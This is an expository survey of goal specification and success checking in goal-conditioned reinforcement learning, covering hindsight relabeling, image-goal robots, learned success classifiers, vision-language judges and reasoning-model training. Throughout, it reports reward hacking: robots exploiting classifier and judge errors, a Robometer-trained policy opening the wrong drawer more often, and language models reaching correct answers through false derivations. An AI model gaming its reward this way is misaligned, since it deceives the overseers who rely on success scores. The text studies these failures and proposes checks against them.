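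Zhao argues in the thesis that rejecting infeasible targets also reduces goal misgeneralization. This can be true only if the agent's wrong goal is unreachable. In the coin game, the agent could reach the end of the level, so a feasibility check would not have rejected that goal.

The experiments also had an unusually clear success test, because the program could check whether two grids were identical. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to DreamerV2, an agent for more complex environments. Its internal states almost never repeat exactly, so they had to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same. They used a distance weighted by covariance, much like the reward in *DisCo RL*. They didn't have enough computing power to report results, so it remains unclear how well the estimates work when the success test is approximate.

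Standard training measurements would not have revealed the original problem. The network can have a low error on its relabeled data and still give absurd answers for impossible targets, because those data contain no impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues could measure the error on such targets only by computing the exact distances in their small grids. In a larger environment, an engineer could record every target the agent chooses, the predicted number of steps and whether the agent arrives. If the agent repeatedly failed to reach targets predicted to be two steps away, that would be a good reason to investigate, though a poor policy could also cause those failures.

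## Evidence from physical robots

A physical robot usually has only a camera to locate objects, so the designer often supplies the goal as a photograph, and a program has to judge success from camera images. The photograph can leave out something important, and the program can misjudge the images.

### What a photograph leaves open

Some photographs don't identify a goal. Researchers testing robot navigation often took the goal picture at a random spot in a building. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* that such a picture may show only a wall or a hallway, which could be almost anywhere.

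A clear picture can be ambiguous too. If a user shows the robot a photograph of a desk, the robot could go to the desk or to the place where the user stood with the camera. Earlier tests required the robot to reach the camera's position. Krantz and colleagues instead accept any of a set of positions near the object from which the robot could see it. For their simulated benchmark, they also kept only pictures that showed most of the object at a reasonable size. A chair had an average of 178 candidate pictures, of which 17 passed.

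When the task is to move objects, the robot also has to know which visible details matter. Batra and colleagues suggest letting it explore the room in both finished and unfinished states so that it can compare them. If the robot's arm is folded to the left in both, the arm's pose can't be part of the goal. But if the robot sees the finished room only in daylight and the unfinished room only at night, the lighting will look like part of the goal.

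### Rewards for matching the arm

The simplest way to compare the camera's view with the goal photograph is to add up the squared differences in brightness between matching pixels. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The cube covers 100 pixels and the arm 1,500, and both differ from the bench by 0.5.

| Difference from the photograph | Pixels affected | Sum of squared differences |
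|---|---|---|
| Cube in the wrong place | 200 | 50 |
| Arm in the wrong pose | 3,000 | 750 |
| Whole picture 0.1 brighter | 10,000 | 100 |

A misplaced object adds to the penalty twice, once where it is and once where it should be. The robot gains 15 times as much by matching the arm to the goal as by moving the cube, and a slightly brighter lamp adds more to the penalty than a misplaced cube. The cube's penalty is also the same at 10 centimeters from the target as at 40, so the robot can't use it to learn which way to push.

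In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) represented each picture by a short list of numbers instead of its pixels. The lists come from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress a picture into such a list and then rebuild the picture from it. The reward is minus the distance between the current picture's list and the goal's list. The robot also practices on "imagined" goals, which are random lists drawn from the same space, and the program uses such goals for half of its relabeling.

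A physical arm pushed a puck to an average of 4.5 centimeters from its target over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 centimeters using hindsight relabeling and pixel distance. The researchers measured these distances by hand. During training they could track only the learned distance, which would also have fallen if the robot had matched the picture without moving the puck correctly.

An autoencoder tends to preserve whatever stands out in a picture, so a distance learned from it can miss whether the task is done. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2019) tested one on a simulated task in which a gripper had to arrange a rope. The learned distance to the goal picture fell to about zero once the gripper reached its place in that picture, although the rope had not moved. A network trained to work out which actions connect two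 pictures had the same fault.

Their own method applies the idea behind relabeling to pictures. The robot's actions were one way to reach the scene in its final picture, so they trained a representation in which planning toward that picture recovers those actions. In the rope task, distance in that representation fell only when the rope approached the right shape.

Yu and colleagues then had a physical robot push a stuffed animal to a target. The action-based network rated the early pictures as close to the goal, which rewarded the robot for doing nothing, and the toy got no farther than the middle of the table. With the new method, the toy reached its target. But they ran each policy only three times, after choosing the version with the highest training reward. They left the autoencoder out of this test because it had done badly in simulation.

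In *Goal-Aware Prediction*, Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020) trained a network to predict the difference between a future picture and the goal picture, so anything identical in both cancels out. In simulation, with 200 attempts per task, this raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of four tasks. They used recordings from real robots only to check the accuracy of the predictions. They expect the method to work less well with moving distractors or changing light, which don't cancel out, and think a person would probably have to indicate what matters. The robot's arm also doesn't cancel out if its pose differs from the one in the goal picture.

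### Training a classifier on pictures of success

A designer can also collect many pictures of the finished task and use them to train a *success classifier*, a network that estimates the probability p that a picture shows success. The reward is log p, which is about −0.01 for a picture rated 99% and −4.6 for one rated 1%. The pictures can show different acceptable outcomes, so a classifier can represent a goal set with many members.

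The classifier also needs pictures of failure, but they can't cover every way to fail. During training, the robot reaches situations unlike any in the pictures, and the classifier may mistakenly give some of them a high score. The robot then learns to repeat those situations. It might, for example, learn to hold the cube in front of the camera, as described earlier.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which Nasiriany and colleagues later used as a comparison. VICE uses the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. After the robot acts, a classifier learns to tell the states the robot reached from the designer's examples of success. The robot then trains on the classifier's new scores, and the cycle repeats. If the robot reaches a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state joins the examples of failure and its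 score falls. Real successes join them too, but their scores stay up because they also resemble the designer's examples.

All the VICE experiments were simulated. A four-legged robot that had to crawl to a spot 3 meters away finished an average of 0.64 meters from it with VICE. With a classifier trained once, in advance, it made almost no progress, finishing 2.71 meters away. VICE also did better than a reward based on the true success test (1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere), probably because the classifier's score rises gradually as the robot approaches. But VICE needed 500 examples of success for this task, 1,000 for a maze and 10,000 for pushing an object.

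### Asking a person about the highest-scoring pictures

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of examples to 80 per task by having a person label some of the robot's pictures during training. At regular intervals, the person is shown the picture that the classifier has scored highest since the last label and marks whether it shows success. This worked better than the usual approach of labeling the pictures the classifier is least sure of. The robot is trained to get high scores, so the mistakes it exploits are among the pictures the classifier scores highest.

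The tests on a physical arm used three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The table shows success rates over ten attempts.

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
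| Book | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The difference between 0% and 100% is too large to be due to chance, but another training run might have produced a different policy. In the simulated versions of these experiments, VICE alone and questions alone often succeeded in some training runs and failed in others.

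In the combined method, a "yes" adds the picture to the examples of success, while a "no" adds nothing because the program already treats every state the robot reaches as a failure. The questions therefore mainly keep the classifier from over-specifying the goal by rejecting good outcomes that the first 80 pictures didn't cover. Counting the robot's own attempts as failures helps keep the classifier from accepting bad outcomes.

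The bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest. With a single goal photograph, it would have gone to the same slot every time. But the person answering the questions also judges from a picture, so a state that looks right only from the camera's position could fool both the person and the classifier.

### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers now often use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to judge whether a robot has completed its task. The designer can describe the task in a sentence instead of collecting examples, but the judgments can be badly wrong. In tests described in *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a recording that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was supposed to put it on. It gave only 2 to a robot that had opened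 a drawer as instructed.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch with such judgments as the only reward. Across 40 tasks, most of them simulated, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks when trained on GPT-5's judgments, 5 with Gemini's, and 24 with those of the researchers' own specialized model. The general-purpose models failed mainly because the robots found ways to get high scores without finishing the task.

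Common errors included missing a brief event, misjudging an object that was partly out of view, and giving credit when an object was only close to its target. When the researchers trained their own model only on videos of experts, robots exploited it more, so examples of imperfect attempts seem to matter. The physical-robot results come from a single training run per method. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

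A simple precaution is to count an attempt as a success only when the model judging it is confident. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model answering "yes" or "no" accepted too many failures. Requiring the probability of "yes" to be above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, and it doesn't filter out failures that the model confidently labels as successes.

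It's hard to give a general false-positive rate for these judges. *FailBench* (2026) collects 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources and finds that the same judge's scores vary widely between sources. Some test sets also contain artificial failures, which a judge can recognize from traces of how they were made.

The judge's false-positive rate can also change as the robot improves. According to *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a better policy can leave fewer failures that are harder for the same judge to detect. Suppose a policy fails 50 times in 100 attempts and the judge misses 5 of those failures. After more training, the policy fails 10 times in 100 attempts and the judge misses 4. The judge misses fewer failures than before, but its false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 40%.

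### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured how a judge's mistakes affect the trained policy. A robot had to open the middle drawer, and a common mistake was opening the upper one. The judge was Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of video. The researchers trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a physical arm, with 120 attempts for each row of this table.

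| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the drawer's true position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures rose from 10 to 29 in 120 attempts after training with Robometer, even though the success rate alone made the training look effective. The gap between the two trained policies is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Larger simulated tests showed the same pattern.

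The cause is how Robometer scores the wrong drawer compared with everything else the robot does. If training rewards high scores but penalizes departures from the original policy, the best new policy satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. For a rough illustration, we can give every attempt the average score for its type in the simulated test and set β to 0.5:

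| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Predicted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

After training, the measured rates were 27% for the middle drawer and 25% for the wrong one. Robometer scored success slightly higher than the wrong drawer, but it scored both above the far more common attempts in which the robot achieved little, so training made both more frequent.

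Robometer's overall accuracy hid how poorly it recognized wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognize, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. In another set of simulated attempts, its standard cutoff accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. Training with that cutoff as part of the reward also made wrong-drawer failures more common.

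### Testing the judge before training

Luo and colleagues propose a check that uses only the untrained policy. Someone runs the policy repeatedly, labels each outcome, and compares the judge's average score for wrong-object attempts with its average for the attempts those mistakes could replace. If the wrong-object average is higher, training will probably make that mistake more common. The check takes 120 to 512 labeled attempts, while a full training run has 5,040.

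The check was right in all nine of their simulated studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements, and in that one the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell to zero. However, the check can find only the kinds of mistake that somebody thinks to label.

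They also found a fix for policies trained in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, redraws the pictures and has Robometer score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earns no credit, because the new pictures show it as it was before the attempt. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. The researchers ran these attempts after the others, so conditions may have differed slightly. The fix also requires an instruction that names everything that should move, unlike "tidy the bench".

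### What people notice at the bench

A person watching a physical robot can notice failures that the success test doesn't measure. In the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a reward based only on the position of the robot's hand. The hand moved straight to the right place, so a test that checked only the hand would have recorded a success, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

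Watching a physical robot helps only if people record what they see. The drawer problem showed up on the physical arm because Luo and colleagues counted wrong-drawer failures separately from other failures. Their count still omits attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, since those are successes. In simulation, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 percentage points, but the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points. The researchers plan to release videos of every physical trial, which would let other people look for problems that nobody counted.

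A rare problem may not appear in a short test. If a policy knocks over a glass in 5% of its attempts, the chance of seeing no knocked-over glass is 86% in three attempts, 60% in ten, and about 0.2% in 120.

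## Evidence from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often train it on mathematics problems by comparing its final answer with a known one, and on computer tasks by checking the result, such as an edited file or an order in an online shop. Most of the experiments below use small open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the exact error rates may not apply to newer models.

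### Text as the state

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes text generation as a goal-reaching problem. The goal is the instruction, the state is the question plus what the model has written so far, and an action is the next token.

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the hindsight bias that comes from random outcomes can't arise while a language model is only writing text. A language model is also much easier to reset than a physical robot, because a program can start it halfway through a solution by pasting in the first half.

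The analogy is looser for working backward. A program can scramble a solved cube to get new starting positions, but text has no equivalent moves. The only state just before a finished solution is the same solution without its last token, so the program needs a complete worked solution to start near the goal.

The goal is also harder to specify. If the success test checks only the final answer, the goal set contains every text that ends in that answer, whatever the reasoning. That set is fine for someone who only wants the answer, but too broad for someone who wants sound reasoning.

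Chance matters again in computer tasks because websites change and remote services fail. The model may also see only part of the state, such as the window that is open.

### Starting near the end of a worked solution

Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Starting from the question, it succeeds once in 32 attempts. If it receives the first four steps, it succeeds half the time.

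*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reverse curriculum from robotics to language models. Its method, R³, usually cuts a correct solution at five or six points, at line breaks where possible. The model receives the question and the text before a cut, then writes the rest. The reward is 1 for the right final answer, 0.1 or 0.2 for a wrong number on mathematics problems, and 0 for anything else. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much during training.

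The staged version starts with the cuts nearest the end of the solution and moves back toward the question, while the final version mixes all the starting points throughout training. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.6% | 60.2% |
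| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Staged reverse curriculum | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| Mixed starting points (R³) | 50.5% | 65.6% |

R³ beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, by 4.1 points on average. The staged version gained only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from mixing the starting points. Xi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when the staged version moved to a new stage, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the easier stages. They report the best result from each training run, so all the reinforcement learning scores may be somewhat too high.

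### A right answer from a false subtraction

One example problem is about movie tickets. A "super ticket" costs 20 dollars, and popcorn with a soda costs 1 dollar extra. An ordinary ticket costs 12 dollars and a soda costs 3. Someone buys the ordinary ticket, a soda and popcorn, and saves 2 dollars compared with the super ticket and snacks. The task is to find the price of the popcorn.

The worked solution has three steps:

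1. The super ticket with snacks costs 20 + 1 = 21.
2. The person spent 21 − 2 = 19.
3. The popcorn costs 19 − 12 − 3 = 4.

On this problem, the staged version would first give the model steps 1 and 2 and train it to produce step 3. It would then give the model only step 1, and finally only the question.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered 19. After R³, it gave the correct answer, 4, and Xi and colleagues present this as an example of better reasoning. But the model's last calculation was 15 − 19 = 4, which is false. It had also mislabeled 19 dollars, the cost without the super ticket, as the cost with it. The solution would still pass the success test, which checks only the final number.

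### Choosing a starting point for each problem

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaBack, a method that adjusts the starting point for each problem because problems differ in difficulty. AdaBack reveals a random fraction of the worked solution and has the model try several times to finish it. If the average reward reaches a threshold, AdaBack reveals less of that solution next time. Otherwise it reveals more.

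One test of AdaBack used an artificial task in which the model receives 16 bits and has to write 16 pairs of bits. The first bit in each pair is free, but the second depends on earlier bits, so a random attempt in the right format succeeds once in 65,536 tries. With AdaBack, Llama 3.2 1B learned the task in under 700 iterations. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it earned only the small reward for correct formatting, and with R³ it reached a reward of 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

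The gains on ordinary mathematics were smaller and less consistent. When models first learned to imitate solutions, the 1B model scored 43.2% on GSM8K with AdaBack, up from 36.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the 3B model's score fell from 72.7% to 70.7%. Without the imitation stage, R³ did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, while AdaBack did better on a harder set of problems. AdaBack didn't help models that quickly solved nearly all their training problems.

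These methods depend on correct worked solutions. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) reports that models reason much worse when they continue from the beginning of an incorrect solution. AdaBack could help find some incorrect solutions. If a worked solution and the answer key disagree, the model may keep failing even when it sees almost the whole solution, so the revealed fraction stays high. An engineer could inspect the problems where the fraction stays high, though some would just be hard. If the solution and the key contain the same wrong answer, the fraction can fall normally, which would hide the error.

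### Agents that start near completion

Many agents learn by *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from the comparison. With a 1% success rate and eight attempts, all eight fail 92% of the time.

In *Where to Start, How to Move* (October 2026), Kim, Bae and colleagues replay the beginning of a successful run before the agent takes over. They tested three model sizes on BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools. When a fixed rule moved the takeover point, training worked better if it began near completion. Dividing the run into finer steps did not consistently help. When the program chose the takeover point using the results of attempts, the agent beat ordinary GRPO even on kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

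Working backward along one successful run can also make an agent's behavior too narrow. Du, Liu and colleagues (*Depth Before Breadth*, November 2026) measured this in a simulated online shop. They sampled a group of eight openings for each task and counted the different action sequences in each group. During the reverse curriculum, the average count fell from 4.08 to 2.21, and late in that stage all eight openings were identical in 46% of groups.

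Du and colleagues then added a second stage in which the agent starts from the beginning and practices from the states it reaches on its own. This raised the average number of different openings to 6.68, though the average later settled at 4.92. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, success rose from 68.8% with the reverse stage alone to 74.7% with both stages, and to 80.2% when they also gave early and late actions separate credit.

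The shop's success test accepts any route to the right purchase, so the narrow behavior came from training, not from an over-specified goal. The success rate alone would not have revealed the narrow behavior. The method also needs reliable resets, which a live website may not allow.

### Learning from a model that has seen the answer

A program can also show the model the correct answer during training. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which trains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads there, a step called *rationalization*. If the reasoning ends in that answer, STaR removes the hint and adds the solution to the training data.

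Putting the answer in the prompt lets the model learn from problems it couldn't solve, but it makes checking the final answer a weak test of the reasoning. If the answer is 4, an explanation that ends in 15 − 19 = 4 would pass. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes another method that adds help to the prompt and calls it the mirror image of hindsight relabeling. Relabeling changes the goal after an attempt, while this method changes the prompt beforehand and then corrects the update for the original prompt.

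Several 2026 papers study *on-policy self-distillation*, which uses the same model in two roles. The student sees only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher, a copy with fixed parameters, reads the student's text along with a reference solution. Training makes the student's next-token probabilities p more like the teacher's probabilities q by minimizing

average over tokens of KL(q ‖ p)

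Suppose the student is about to write either "19 − 15" or "15 − 19" in the ticket problem. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 40% and 60%. If we treat each option as one token, the KL term is 0.55. It falls to 0.04 if the student raises its probability for the correct subtraction to 80%. The teacher can therefore correct a bad step even when the final answer is right.

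This training objective has no separate success test, so a mistake in the reference solution can become part of the goal. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) prompts the teacher to reason independently but also to reach the reference's final answer. If that answer is wrong, the prompt steers the teacher toward the mistake.

A correct reference can also cause trouble by effectively over-specifying the goal. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out that in the standard method, one complete solution determines the target at every token. If the student has found a different valid route, the teacher may pull it back toward the reference.

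It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the reference solutions. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites other comparisons in which models improved without being given a solution to the particular problem. A higher test score therefore can't show that the reference solutions were correct.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes a variant that uses the majority vote of the model's own attempts instead of outside answers. If most attempts make the same mistake, the majority answer becomes a misplaced goal, and the agreement makes it look trustworthy.

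### How common is faulty reasoning?

Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found such flaws in 20% to 40% of correct answers from several models before reinforcement learning. During training, the flaws became much less common but did not disappear. The paper suggests that flawed solutions help at first by letting the model earn rewards sooner, but later reinforce unreliable reasoning.

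*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct answers. The researchers then used a model that scores individual steps to discard the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers. This removed 66% of the flawed ones and lowered the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Discarding half at random would have removed 50% of the flawed ones, so the filter helped only moderately.

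In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers read solutions from a version of Qwen3-4B and found several kinds of error that the final answer hid:

- The model finds x = −5 when x is really 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value.
- It divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, which turns out not to matter.
- It uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number.
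- It makes disconnected or invalid steps and then suddenly writes the correct result, which the paper calls a "miracle step".

A miracle step is a more serious error than forgetting to check for zero. The missing check may be easy to fix, but a miracle step gives the reader no reason to trust the method on another problem.

Human readers and judges of individual steps exposed these flaws. If a held-out test, which uses problems the model hasn't trained on, checks only final answers, it can expose a bad method only when that method produces wrong answers. It counts flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer as a success.

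Answer checks can also be too strict. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that one rule-based checker had marked wrong in a mathematics dataset and found that 38.5% were right. The main cause was that the answer or the answer key contained ordinary language that the checker failed to match. The same success test can therefore reject a correct answer because of its wording and accept a correct answer reached through a false derivation.

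### Changing the instruction to match the output

Hindsight relabeling keeps the model's output and changes the instruction. In 2023, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a program check each final answer and write a new instruction to match the result. They then trained the model on the output as a correct response to the new instruction, so it could learn from wrong answers too.

"The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers" describes a method that trains a model on its wrong answers as well as its correct ones, by pairing each wrong answer with an instruction it satisfies. With FLAN-T5-large on 12 reasoning tasks, average accuracy was about 68%, compared with 56% when the model imitated only its correct answers and 35% with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The gains varied by task, and on word sorting, accuracy was 3.4% with or without the wrong answers.

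A newer method, from *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), deletes the requirements that a response failed to meet. Suppose an instruction asks for two labeled paragraphs in capital letters, and the model writes them in lowercase. The method removes the request for capital letters and gives the response a reward of 1. It also keeps the original instruction with a reward of 0, so training still includes the failure.

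Programs check simple requirements such as length, and DeepSeek-V3.1 judges others such as style. If DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly marks a requirement as failed, the rewritten instruction omits it, but the response still satisfies the remaining requirements. If it wrongly marks a requirement as met, the requirement stays in the instruction and the model gets a reward for breaking it.

On IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, Llama 3.2 3B scored 83.6% with this method and 79.1% when the reward was the share of requirements met. Qwen3 4B scored 86.3% and 85.8%, respectively. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge in both training and evaluation, so a model could score higher on evaluations that use this judge by learning its mistakes. The IFEval gains don't have this problem because IFEval doesn't depend on the judge.

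*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels wrong calculations as solutions to a modified problem. This is risky, as the ticket example shows. The answer 19 is wrong for the price of the popcorn but right for the total the person spent. Changing the question to ask for the total would make the answer correct, but the model's text would still say that popcorn costs 19 dollars, and training would treat that false statement as part of a success.

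### Failed agent runs as successes at another task

Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a price limit. It compares seven suppliers, but the one it picks is slightly too expensive. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, published in March 2026, turns such a failure into a successful price comparison. The method has four steps:

1. Discard runs with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. List what the run actually achieved.
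3. Have GPT-4o mini write a request that the run satisfies, then have Qwen2.5 72B check it. Each model gives a confidence score.
4. Train on the run with the new request, and teach the model that this request fits the run better than the original one.

Ding collected 3,000 failed GPT-3.5 Turbo runs on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks. Three people with doctorates in language processing checked a sample of the new labels. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B.

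| Training method | Invalid labels | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Only one judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No failure detection | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No confidence cutoff | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random new requests | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful runs only | Not applicable | 17.8% |

Methods with more invalid labels generally performed worse. Removing the confidence cutoff lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points, although it also changed which runs the model trained on. It's less certain that the second judge improved the labels. The human reviewers found about 4 invalid labels among 137 with two judges and 10 among 169 with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

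It is puzzling that the model trained with random requests did better than one trained only on successes, since those requests should rarely match the runs. Perhaps it still learned something useful about operating websites. But when Ding trained the model on the same failed runs with their original requests, it succeeded only 13.9% of the time. The benefit of correct relabeling is therefore hard to separate from other differences in training.

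If no request passes both judges, the program can still accept one that the first judge rated slightly below the cutoff, without a check by the second. The filter also wrongly rejects some labels, since the human reviewers considered 39% of a small sample of rejected labels valid.

Even a valid label shows only that the run worked once. On ToolBench, a benchmark for using online services, tool errors made up 25% of the failures Ding collected, so a success there may depend partly on whether a service responded. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), the agent carries out the relabeled task again, which gives some evidence that the success can be repeated. Relabeling raised the share of passing runs in the training data from 50% to about 66%, and the paper reports that the agent's own success rates rose as well.

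*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels failed robot runs with new instructions, then uses a vision-language model to judge whether each run completed its new task. The model can also answer "unsure", and unconvincing labels receive little or no reward.

### Checking finished computer tasks

Programs that check computer tasks can have the same problems as goal photographs. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the checker for office work compares the agent's file with a reference file. *AJ-Bench* (2026) warns that such scripts can miss details and unusual cases, so its researchers inspected every run by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a mathematics checker may reject a correct answer because of its format.

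A matching file also doesn't show what else the agent changed. The agent might have edited the right document but deleted another one. Annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) checked whether the agent in each run had followed the instruction and whether it had caused harmful side effects. They also marked bad actions within successful runs.

Sometimes the task itself is faulty. Reviewers for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) decide separately whether the goal is valid enough to evaluate and whether the agent made progress toward it. If the reference file contains wrong figures, an agent that reproduces them will pass the file comparison, so someone has to check the figures against the original request.
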